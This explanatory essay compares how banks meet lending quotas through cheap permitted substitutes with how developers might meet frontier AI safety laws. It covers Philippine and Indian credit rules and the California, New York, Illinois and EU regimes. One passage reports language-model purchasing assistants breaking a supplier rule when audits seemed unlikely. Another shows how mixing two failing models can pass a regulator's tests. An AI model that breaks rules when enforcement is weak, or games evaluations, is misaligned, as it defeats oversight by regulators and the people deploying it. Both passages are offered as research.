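# How firms meet safety mandates through the cheapest permitted substitute: lessons from lending quotas for AI law

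## What lending quotas and AI safety laws require

Directed credit rules require banks to lend a set share of their funds to chosen sectors or borrowers, such as farmers, small firms or poor households. In 2020, the Philippines' Agri-Agra law required banks to set aside 25% of their loanable funds for the countryside, with 10% for the beneficiaries of land reform and 15% for other agricultural borrowers. Banks had ₱7,136 billion in loanable funds, so they owed about ₱1,784 billion. According to the Agricultural Credit Policy Council's *Banks’ Compliance with the Agri-Agra Law (RA 10000)*, they supplied ₱714 billion, or 10% of their loanable funds. Nearly half of that, ₱333 billion, was in bonds and other assets that the law accepted in place of farm loans. Loans to the intended borrowers came to 5.3% of loanable funds, about a fifth of the 25% quota.

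Governments are now writing mandates for the companies that build the most capable AI models. A mandate here is a legal duty to do more of something than a firm otherwise would, such as lending to smallholders or checking a model for dangerous abilities before release. AI developers have been subject to such laws only briefly, but banks have been for decades, and published figures on their compliance show what firms do when a law leaves them a cheaper way to satisfy it.

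### Substitute compliance

Substitute compliance means meeting a mandate, or settling liability for missing it, by doing something cheaper than what lawmakers intended. A bank might buy an approved bond, pay a penalty, or reclassify a loan it would have made anyway.

Evasion differs from permitted substitution because it depends on the regulator not finding out. A bank that records a loan to a fictitious farmer has broken the rule, and a good inspector could catch it. A bank that holds an approved bond instead is complying, so an inspector can do nothing about it. Philippine supervisors count these bonds openly, on a separate line beneath the loans. If legislators dislike the result, they have to change what the law accepts.

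Substitute compliance is harder to separate from efficient flexibility, where a firm achieves the rule's aim at lower cost. India lets a bank that lends more than its quota sell the surplus to a bank that lends less, as a one-year priority sector lending certificate (PSLC). The seller keeps the loans and their risk. The buyer meets its quota without lending more, but the seller has still made the extra loans to borrowers such as farmers. In *Economic impact analysis of Priority Sector Lending*, a working paper from the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, Dev, Sehra and colleagues (2026) find that the certificates let banks specialise without a significant effect on growth, and judge them effective and efficient. They also find that the buying banks dominate in underserved areas, which could widen regional gaps, although they find no clear trend when they look for this effect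 district by district.

Whether a certificate counts as flexibility or as a substitute therefore depends on the purpose of the quota. Trading the surplus is flexibility if India wants a national total of farm credit, but buying a certificate is a substitute if India wants the large bank with a branch in a poor district to lend there. A seller whose ordinary business is small rural loans might have made them without a quota, in which case the trade settles the buyer's obligation but adds no credit.

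### Why governments direct credit

Without a mandate, banks turn away some borrowers who would have repaid. Dev and colleagues list the usual explanations. A lender cannot see how risky a small borrower is or how hard he will work, and raising the interest rate drives off cautious borrowers and pushes the rest towards riskier ventures. Stiglitz and Weiss showed in 1981 that lenders may therefore ration credit, refusing some applicants even if they offer to pay more. Large banks also rely on audited accounts and standard financial criteria, which smallholders and tiny firms often cannot satisfy. Small banks rely more on knowing the customer, though how much of an advantage this gives them is disputed. Higher administrative costs, higher default risk and prejudice also lead banks to refuse borrowers.

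A quota shifts lending towards these borrowers. The first loans it shifts probably do more good than they would have done elsewhere. Later loans do less good, and past some point the economy as a whole loses, though a government may still want the lending for the sake of fairness. Studies that Dev and colleagues review link directed lending to falling rural poverty and to growth in small firms, while one on Belarus links its expansion to lower productivity.

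Their own test compares quarterly lending in Indian districts from 2020 to 2025 with satellite readings of night-time light, a proxy for economic output. In most districts, faster growth in priority lending made no statistically significant difference to output over two years. Output responded least in the tenth of districts with the least priority lending. Night-time light measures farm output poorly, so the test could easily miss a real gain to smallholders. Still, the result complicates any simple objection to substitutes. Banks have most reason to avoid the loans that cost them most to make, and some of those loans may add little to growth, even if borrowers need them.

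### How a quota works

Every quota starts from a base, the sum on which the regulator calculates it, and a target, which is a percentage of that base. Most have sub-targets as well, so that a bank cannot fill the whole quota with its easiest borrowers. Banks report their totals to a supervisor, and a bank that misses the target faces some consequence. The arithmetic is short:

*shortfall = (target × base) − qualifying loans − accepted substitutes*

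For Philippine banks at the end of 2020, the shortfall was (0.25 × 7,136) − 381 − 333, or about 1,070 billion pesos. A bank can reduce its shortfall by making more qualifying loans, holding more of the accepted substitutes, stretching the definition of what qualifies, or shrinking its base. It can also leave the shortfall as it is and accept the consequence.

Philippine banks were more reluctant to lend to land-reform beneficiaries than to provide general farm credit. They reached 9% against the 15% sub-target for general farm credit, but only 1% against the 10% sub-target for land-reform beneficiaries, and almost a third of that 1% was alternative compliance.

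### Three credit regimes

India's priority sector lending scheme dates from the 1970s. Most banks must direct at least 40% of their adjusted net bank credit (ANBC), a regulatory measure of their lending, to priority sectors, which include agriculture, micro enterprises, exporters and disadvantaged groups. They can lend directly, acquire qualifying loans from other banks, lend through microfinance institutions and other non-bank lenders, or buy certificates, which the Reserve Bank of India introduced in 2016. A bank that still falls short must place low-interest deposits in the Rural Infrastructure Development Fund (RIDF) or similar funds. Dev and colleagues find that small finance banks and nationalised banks exceed their targets by lending directly, while the State Bank of India and the private Indian banks use indirect instruments to reach theirs.

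The Philippine law, as it stood in 2020, separated direct compliance (loans to the intended borrowers) from alternative compliance (bonds and other assets accepted in their place), and penalized any shortfall. Compliance varied widely by type of bank. According to the Agricultural Credit Policy Council, rural and cooperative banks put 26% of their loanable funds toward compliance, above the combined quota, and seven-eighths of that was direct. Universal and commercial banks, which held 95% of the system's loanable funds, put in 9.9%, and almost half of that was alternative. The next year was similar, with total compliance across all banks rising to 10.7% of loanable funds, 48% of it alternative.

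The US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 relies on examinations rather than a lending quota. Federal regulators assess how well each bank helps to meet the credit needs of the communities where it operates, including low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, and publish one of four ratings, from "outstanding" down to "substantial noncompliance". They also weigh the bank's record when it applies to merge or to open a branch. The pressure on a bank therefore depends on the examiner's judgement and on whether the bank plans to make such an application. A substitute under this act is any activity that the examiner counts in the bank's favour and that costs the bank less than new lending to those neighbourhoods.

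### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. The acts place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which must exceed thresholds for both training compute and revenue. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models.

All four laws address extreme harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder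 or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. California's list is similar. In Europe, developers may sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and this code adds harmful manipulation to the list, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

Unlike a lending quota, none of these laws sets an amount of safety that a developer must supply. The American state laws chiefly require documents. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three acts as focused on transparency and reporting,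 with little substantive restriction on building or releasing models. Europe's code covers more of the safety work itself. Its signatories agree to run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and to give the evaluators adequate access, time and computing power.

This makes it harder to say what would count as a substitute. An accurate report is all a state needs from a developer if it only wants disclosure, but if it wants safer models, a report that changes nothing in the laboratory is a cheap substitute. New York's legislature wanted both. The findings in the amended bill, on the New York State Senate's site, declare an intent to "create more transparency" and add that collective safety depends in part on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. A developer could file every document on time and still fail to serve the second purpose.

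New York's legislature rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after passing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". She then signed a second bill that aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists additions that go beyond California's act, including a disclosure statement that large developers must file and a charge for the cost of administration.

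| Law | Main duties | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | Kodama and Chen; DLA Piper |
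| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar to California, without its whistleblower protections; more detailed framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement and administrative charge | 1 January 2027 | Kodama and Chen; DLA Piper; BillTrack50 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Disclosure statement and fee; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; whistleblower protections | 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |
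| Illinois, same act | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and limit systemic risks; evaluate and secure models; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Kodama and Chen |

The EU row covers the most capable models. Every provider of a general-purpose model also has lighter duties under the AI Act, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of its training data.

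Illinois has two rows because law firms have read the start date of its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, differently. Section 99 puts the whole act into effect on 1 January 2027, but section 10 delays two of its duties, the framework and the audit, until 2028. DLA Piper gives the 2027 date, whereas Cooley gives 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. In the audit, an outside party checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

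Because Illinois's requirements take effect on different dates, a large developer that releases a model there during 2027 must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. The gap should be small in practice, since California already requires one from companies of this size and New York will from January 2027.

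A federal statute could override the state acts, but none appears to have done so by early December 2026. DLA Piper noted in July that there was no such statute, and public reporting since then has covered only drafts and debate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms, and let the federal government block releases.

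The dispute continued in December, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported competing views from a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible. Developers preparing for 1 January 2027 have to plan for the New York and Illinois laws as written.

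## How a firm chooses the cheapest way to comply

Suppose a firm cares only about cost, and the law gives it several ways to meet a duty. It will start with the cheapest activity that counts and do as much of it as the law allows, then move to the next cheapest, and so on until it has met the duty. If the next activity would cost more than the penalty for falling short, the firm will stop and pay the penalty on the rest.

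In symbols, the firm owes a quota *Q*. It chooses an amount *xᵢ* of each accepted activity *i*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit and counts only up to a cap *Kᵢ*. It leaves a shortfall *s* and pays a penalty *f* on each unit of it. Its problem is to

*minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ + f·s, subject to Σ xᵢ + s = Q, with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ Kᵢ and s ≥ 0*

Each *cᵢ* is the extra cost compared with what the firm would have done without the law. For a new farm loan, that is the return the bank gives up elsewhere, plus the work of finding and checking the borrower. For a bond, it is mostly lost interest. Relabelling costs less up front, because the bank has already made the loan, but the bank may get caught:

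*cost of relabelling = paperwork + probability of detection × sanction*

If the legal definition is loose enough for the new label to be lawful, only the paperwork remains.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a bank owes 100 in new farm loans, which would cost it 3.0 to make. Approved bonds cost 1.0 per 100, but the law accepts only 40 of them. Relabelling existing loans, of which the bank has plenty, costs 0.2 per 100 in paperwork and carries a 10% chance of a sanction of 10, so its expected cost is 0.2 + 10% × 10 = 1.2. The fine is 0.5 per 100 of shortfall.

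The fine is the cheapest option, so the bank pays it on everything. The regulator then tightens the rules in four cumulative steps.

| Rule change | New lending | Bonds | Relabelled loans | Shortfall fined | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine of 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Fine rises to 2 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Detection rises to 40% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Fine rises to 5 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
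| Bonds no longer count | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

When the fine rises to 2, the bank buys 40 of bonds for 0.4 and relabels 60 for 0.72. Better detection then raises the cost of relabelling to 4.2 per 100, so the bank goes back to paying the fine on that 60. It starts lending only when the fine exceeds 3.0, and it still keeps the bonds until the regulator abolishes them.

The bank lends to meet the last unit of its duty only when lending is cheaper than every other route still open. Until then, closing one route moves the bank to the next. In the example, the bank's costs more than triple, from 0.5 to 1.6, before it makes any new loans. A regulator who watched only one route at a time would twice have thought the rule was working, first when the shortfall disappeared and again when the relabelling stopped.

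The result also depends on which route the regulator closes. If the regulator had raised the fine straight to 5 and left detection at 10%, the bank would have relabelled 60 and lent nothing. No fine on shortfalls, however large, would have changed that, because relabelling costs more than lending only if detection exceeds 28%. With the fine at 2 and detection at 10%, the government could also get 60 in new loans through a subsidy that cut the cost of lending to 1.1.

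Importers in the Philippines switched between routes in a similar way, though they were committing customs fraud rather than using a permitted substitute. From late 1989, the government required foreign inspectors to check shipments from nine Asian countries and territories before departure, but exempted any shipment with a declared value under $5,000. Importers split up or undervalued their shipments to get below the limit. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) compared these imports with imports from countries outside the scheme. Use of the low-value exemption fell by 1.6% of the value of imports from the inspected countries, while shipments through duty-exempt export processing zones rose by 2.7%. Yang detected no change in total duty avoidance. Counting the cost of the extra inspections, the government lost an estimated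 $36.8 million over 15 months.

Yang also adds to the simple model the fixed cost of setting up a new route, such as creating a front company. An importer will pay this cost only if it can avoid enough duty by doing so. Consistent with this, the shift was largest for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. Once an importer has paid the set-up cost, the new route may be cheaper to run than the old one, so closing the old one can increase avoidance. If mandates work the same way, the largest firms will be the quickest to adopt substitutes that need lawyers or a new corporate structure.

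### Becker's expected sanction

The practice of multiplying a sanction by the chance of incurring it goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from the other uses of his time and money. If the offence brings him income *Y*, and he faces a probability *p* of conviction and a punishment *f*, his expected utility is

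*p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)*

Only the product of *p* and *f* matters to someone indifferent to risk. In the invented example, the regulator could have had the same effect by quadrupling the sanction for relabelling instead of the chance of detection. Raising the punishment has more effect than raising its likelihood on people who dislike risk, and the reverse is true of people who enjoy it. Because catching offenders costs money and collecting fines costs little, the cheapest policy against offenders indifferent to risk is in theory to catch very few and fine them heavily.

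That theory assumes that firms are punished once they are detected. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent notices to almost 8,000 firms that had reported less revenue than their customers' and banks' records implied. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that only 10–20% of the firms filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms did not respond, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them. The probability in the model therefore has to be the chance that a firm is both detected and punished.

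Becker also gives the best argument for letting firms pay. He treats a fine as the price of an offence, and calculates that it should equal the harm one more offence does to everyone else plus the cost of catching the offender. A firm that still gains after paying this much has covered the damage, so society has no economic reason to stop it. Suppose the public loses 0.4 when the bank fails to lend 100 to farmers. A fine of 0.5 more than covers that, and forcing the bank to spend 3.0 on lending would be wasteful. If the public loses 4, the fine is far too low. People who disagree about whether banks should be allowed to pay instead of lending are therefore partly disagreeing about how much the missing loans were worth, which few regulators have measured.

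Becker accepted that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay. Lawmakers wrote the AI acts with harm that large in mind. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so it can include harm so large that a fine equal to it would bankrupt the developer.

### Work that the rule does not measure

The cost model covers only activities that count towards the duty. Firms also do useful work that no regulator counts, and a mandate can reduce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Since the teacher has limited time and attention, a bonus for test scores draws effort away from whatever the tests don't measure.

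They then work out how large the bonus should be. If the tests are perfectly accurate, their formula reduces to

*bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*

*B₁* is the value of a little more measured work, and *B₂* is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio comes from the teacher's cost of effort and is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. The right bonus is therefore the value gained from measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the value displaced is larger, it is best to pay no bonus, even though the tests are accurate and measure useful skills.

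Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage with no bonus is best under three assumptions: the two kinds of work draw on the same pool of attention, the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the worker will put in a reasonable effort without a bonus. The third assumption matters most for mandates. If a firm would do no unmeasured work voluntarily, a strict rule on measured work has none to displace and so does little damage. But if doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the ratio turns negative and the bonus should be larger. For example, a bank that opens a rural branch to meet its quota may learn enough about local farmers to serve them better in other ways.

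The theory suggests that an AI law could increase the number of reports and tests while drawing staff away from safety work that is harder to count, such as looking for dangers that no test yet covers. That would happen only if the same people did both kinds of work and the developer did not hire more. Besides weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose restricting the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

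Ecuadorian firms that corrected their tax returns reported more revenue, which the tax authority could check. Of those told the exact revenue figure, 36% reported that amount. But Carrillo and colleagues found that firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so their tax bills hardly changed. They most often put the increase under "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify.

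A rule that measures the right things may still accept a combination of models that improves nothing. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, model a regulator who can observe an AI service's results but not its inner workings. They prove that the regulator can keep out every failing provider and admit every passing one only if a mixture of failing models always fails too. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a law requires an average score above 65 on each of two tests. One model scores 90 and 50, and another scores 50 and 90, so each fails one test. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random averages 70 on both tests and passes. In the cost model, this mixture is an additional, cheap way to comply.

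### What the cost model leaves out

A firm may do what the law intended even when a cheaper route is open, because doing so also benefits the firm. The model can account for this benefit by subtracting it from the cost. In the second row of the invented example, the bank buys bonds and relabels loans. If real lending also earned it 2.2 per 100 in goodwill and future customers, the net cost of lending would be 0.8, less than any other route, and the bank would lend the full 100.

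A firm may also count lost reputation as part of the penalty for not complying. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company complies when *k < ρ(F + L)*, where *k* is the cost of complying, *ρ* the chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, *F* the fine and *L* the loss of reputation. In its illustrative figures for a company that holds personal data in India, complying costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss 1 billion. Complying is then cheaper if *ρ* exceeds 2.9%. Without the reputational loss, the threshold would be 4%. The paper concludes that an under-resourced regulator threatens compliance more than a small fine does. However, the inequality compares full compliance only with not complying. A company that could satisfy the regulator with a substitute costing 20 million rupees would prefer that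 to complying in full, whatever the fine.

AI developers probably differ from banks in their exposure to lawsuits. A bank that buys bonds instead of lending to farmers seldom owes those farmers anything. A developer that files a thin safety report may satisfy the statute and still be sued if its model injures someone. Real testing therefore benefits the developer beyond compliance, so a cheap substitute should tempt it less than it tempted banks, at least for harms that a court could trace to the developer.

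Managers and staff may also follow a rule because they think it is right or respect the authority behind it. Becker allowed for this with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, but he treated it as separate from the fine. Stating a fine may weaken these motives. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants under a rule that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a plain requirement, Gemini 3 Flash recommended a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the rate fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a large fine, it returned to 100%. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100% under the small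 fine.

In the cost model, adding a fine can never reduce compliance, so the model cannot explain the drop. Okamoto and colleagues attribute it to the fine turning a prohibition into a price. A simpler explanation is that the prompt revealed how weak enforcement was, since a calculating firm that had expected stricter enforcement would also comply less. The behaviour of software is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but it matters directly to a firm that delegates its purchasing to such a system.

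Some firms would do the intended act without a mandate. The Philippine rural and cooperative banks that exceeded their quota may be among them. For such a firm, the mandate adds almost no cost and almost no lending, so the firm's high compliance is weak evidence of whether the mandate works.

Finally, the model covers one firm at a time, but a mandate on one firm can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator imposes a weak safety standard on the specialist alone, the developer can invest less in safety, because the specialist must bring the product up to the standard anyway. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been with no standard.

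## Paying the penalty instead of complying

The simplest option in the cost model is to leave the quota unfilled and pay the penalty. Philippine banks did so for more than a decade. The Agri-Agra law of 2009 set quotas of 10% for land-reform beneficiaries and 15% for other farm credit, with a penalty of 0.5% of any shortfall. A central bank official said in 2021 that banks had paid an average of about ₱2 billion a year in penalties since 2011, according to BusinessWorld's *Banks pay P2B yearly for failure to meet agri-agra quotas, BSP says*.

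That seems too little. At the end of 2020, banks were about ₱1,070 billion short of the quotas. A 0.5% charge on that shortfall comes to about ₱5.4 billion.

The method of calculation does not explain the difference. Under the central bank's rules, in Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *BSP Circular No. 736* (2011), a bank pays every quarter:

*penalty for the quarter = 0.00125 × shortfall at the end of the quarter*

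Four such payments add up to 0.5%, so a bank with a constant shortfall gets no discount.

The average is low because the shortfall started small. The circular counted as loanable funds only the net increase in deposits and other funding since 20 April 2010, so in 2011 the quotas applied to about a year's growth. Banks also lent a larger share of these funds to the two sectors at first. In 2011 farm credit was 32.3% of loanable funds, more than double its quota, and land-reform credit was 4.4%, according to Inquirer's *BSP wants agri-agra law strengthened*. By 2019 the two figures had fallen to 10.8% and 1.1%. Surplus land-reform loans could make up for missing farm loans, but not the reverse, so the early penalties probably came mainly from the land-reform quota.

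The amounts for later dates come from Villar's Senate bill, *S. No. 1585*, Dela Cerna's *Agri-agra law violation fines surge to P13B* (2021), the Agricultural Credit Policy Council, and Manila Bulletin's *BSP pushes for sustainable finance as Agri-Agra law compliance*. The table applies the 0.5% charge to each amount. The 2019 bases are estimates worked back from the reported percentages.

| Date | Loanable funds (₱ billion) | Supplied | Shortfall | Penalty at that rate for a year |
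|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 4,960 | 711 | 529 | 2.6 |
| December 2019 | 6,170 | 734 | 809 | 4.0 |
| December 2020 | 7,136 | 714 | 1,070 | 5.4 |
| December 2021 | 7,992 | 852 | 1,146 | 5.7 |
| June 2022 | 8,223 | 848 | 1,208 | 6.0 |

The central bank collected ₱13.4 billion in penalties from 2011 to 2018, one of its managing directors told senators (The Manila Times, 2021). If the shortfall rose evenly between the dates in the table, banks owed roughly ₱3.3 billion more for 2019 and ₱4.9 billion for 2020. That makes ₱21.6 billion over ten years, or ₱2.2 billion a year, close to the official average. *Opening Statement of Sen. Cynthia Villar* (2021) gives a total of only ₱10.3 billion by the end of 2020, but about two weeks later the central bank told senators that it had collected more than that by 2018.

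By mid-2022, banks were incurring penalties at about three times the average rate that officials quoted, but the sums were still small relative to the banks' business. A bank that supplied none of the required credit would have paid 0.5% on a quarter of its loanable funds, or 0.125% of the total.

### Why banks preferred to pay

A bank paid a penalty of 50 centavos a year for every ₱100 it failed to lend to farmers, and it could lend that ₱100 to someone else. Farm lending was therefore more profitable than paying the penalty only if its return after costs was within half a percentage point of the bank's best alternative. If a farm loan carried the same interest rate as the alternative but cost one percentage point more in defaults and administration, the bank made more money by paying the penalty.

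Bruce Tolentino, a member of the central bank's Monetary Board, thought many banks had made this calculation. He said in The Philippine Star's *Banks pay P6 B penalties for failure to meet agri-agra thresholds* that they preferred the penalty because "farmers are poor credit risks", and that the law acted like a tax.

The central bank's governor, Benjamin Diokno, gave other reasons, according to *PH banks fined billions for non-compliance with Agri-Agra law* (Villanueva, 2021). He blamed borrowers' difficulty in securing land-reform credit, a lack of visible projects that banks could finance, a shortage of eligible bonds, and the time it took to accredit those bonds. The 2011 circular helps to explain the first reason, because a land-reform beneficiary counted towards the quota only with an endorsement from the nearest Department of Agrarian Reform office.

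A higher penalty would have produced more loans if the obstacle was credit risk, but would mostly have raised more money if there were too few eligible borrowers. The rural and cooperative banks exceeded the combined quota, which suggests that lenders who knew their customers could find sound borrowers. But those banks held only ₱94 billion in loanable funds, so their success does not prove that the big banks could have made more than a trillion pesos in new farm loans.

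Diokno's complaint about bonds fits the cost model. If banks wanted more bonds than they could find, then bonds cost them less than the penalty, and they had reached the cap on this substitute.

*S.B. No. 1828*, filed by Senator Imee Marcos (2023), proposed to raise the penalty from 0.5% to 2%. Marcos wrote in the explanatory note that most banks were choosing to pay. At the shortfall of June 2022, the higher rate would have cost them about ₱24 billion a year. Banks for which farm lending cost an extra 0.5% to 2% would have had reason to lend. Banks with higher costs would have paid four times as much, or looked harder for bonds and for existing loans to relabel. The bill would also have made bank officials personally liable, along with central bank officials who failed to sanction them. It could not have worked as drafted, because it amended the 2009 act, which Congress had replaced six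 months earlier.

Farmers got some benefit from the penalties. The central bank kept 10% for its costs and split the rest between a fund that guarantees farm loans and the state crop insurer. For each ₱100 of missing credit, the fund and the insurer together received 45 centavos a year.

### What the 2022 law changed

The replacement law, *Republic Act No. 11901* (Congress of the Philippines, 2022), merged the two quotas into a single 25% quota, so banks no longer need a separate amount of land-reform credit. It also expanded the list of qualifying loans to include those for farm tourism, green projects, sustainable finance and public rural infrastructure, which the act defines to include highways, airports, hydropower, government buildings and hospitals.

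The act also reset the base used to calculate the quota. For the first year, loanable funds still meant funds raised since April 2010. After that, the quota applies only to growth since 18 August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BSP amends rules on mandatory development financing*. A bank's deposit growth over the thirteen years under the old law therefore no longer adds to the amount it must lend.

The act kept the penalty at 0.5% "or at rates prescribed by the BSP Monetary Board", which lets the board raise it without going back to Congress. When the central bank issued its rules that November, it left the rate at 0.5% a year (Manila Bulletin, *BSP sets rules on banks' mandatory agri financing*, 2022).

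Congress did change where the penalty money goes. The central bank now keeps 5%, and 20% pays for training and institution-building through two state banks. The remaining 75% goes into a special fund, which uses 35% of its money to divide collectively titled land among its owners and 65% for cheap loans to farmers and fishers. Just under half of each penalty therefore becomes farm credit, but that is only about 24 centavos a year for each ₱100 that a bank does not lend.

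On the whole, the law required less of banks and left the penalty for falling short unchanged. The exception is that loans benefiting land-reform beneficiaries, their communities or other priority sectors now count at ten times their value. A bank with a shortfall used to save half a centavo a year in penalties for each peso it lent to such a borrower, and now saves five centavos. That is a stronger incentive to make these loans than Marcos's 2% penalty would have been. But the tenfold count also reduces how much a bank must lend, because it could fill its whole 25% quota with such loans worth 2.5% of its loanable funds.

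According to *Agriculture loans surge to P3.2 trillion* (Ta-Asan, 2024), banks reported compliance of 37.7% by June 2023, up from 10.3% a year earlier, and Tolentino said that penalties had fallen about sixfold. Because the penalty rate did not change, the banks' reported shortfalls must have shrunk for penalties to fall that far.

### When people read a fine as a price

The Philippine figures show that banks paid the penalty, but don't compare them with similar banks that faced no penalty. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had a comparison group in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), their study of parents in Haifa, Israel, who collected their children late from day care.

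The study covered ten private centres, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*. In the first four weeks, before any fine, the researchers counted about eight late arrivals per centre each week, according to a summary by the Israeli consultancy Zviran. Six centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, which they added to the monthly bill. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of the 17th week, but lateness stayed high. At the other four centres, which never had a fine, lateness hardly changed throughout the study.

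*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation that the fine turned the extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt obliged to be on time now felt they were buying a service. But parents also learned from the fine that being late would lead to nothing worse than a 10-shekel charge. Okamoto and colleagues' experiment with software purchasing assistants left the same two explanations open. Parents in Haifa kept coming late after the fine ended, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since parents who had learned how little lateness cost would not have forgotten it.

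The study provides limited evidence about banks or AI developers. It covers ten centres in one city and a single small fine, so it does not show that a large fine would backfire. The parents also knew the teacher who had to stay late, whereas few bank directors meet the farmers their banks have not lent to. A fine cannot remove guilt that a firm never felt, so such a firm should respond to a higher fine by reducing its shortfall.

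The design of the fine matters too. A French city that fined late parents saw the opposite of the Haifa result. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme, scaled the charge to the length of the delay and the family's income, and kept the power to exclude a child as a last resort. Parents there could not assume they were free to be late as long as they paid.

The Philippine regulator thought banks were treating the penalty as a price, as parents did in the Haifa daycare study. This is better evidence than the fall in farming and fishing's share of bank lending, which dropped from 12.3% in 2010 to 2.4% in May 2020, according to the Inquirer. That share would also have fallen if banks had simply expanded their consumer and property lending faster.

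### How large the AI fines are

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

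According to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement, New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

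The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with turnover below €500 million. Above that, the maximum is about 11 days of sales, so it grows with the company. The American maximums are fixed. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. If the Commission counted all of Alphabet's turnover, its maximum fine on Google would be about $12 billion.

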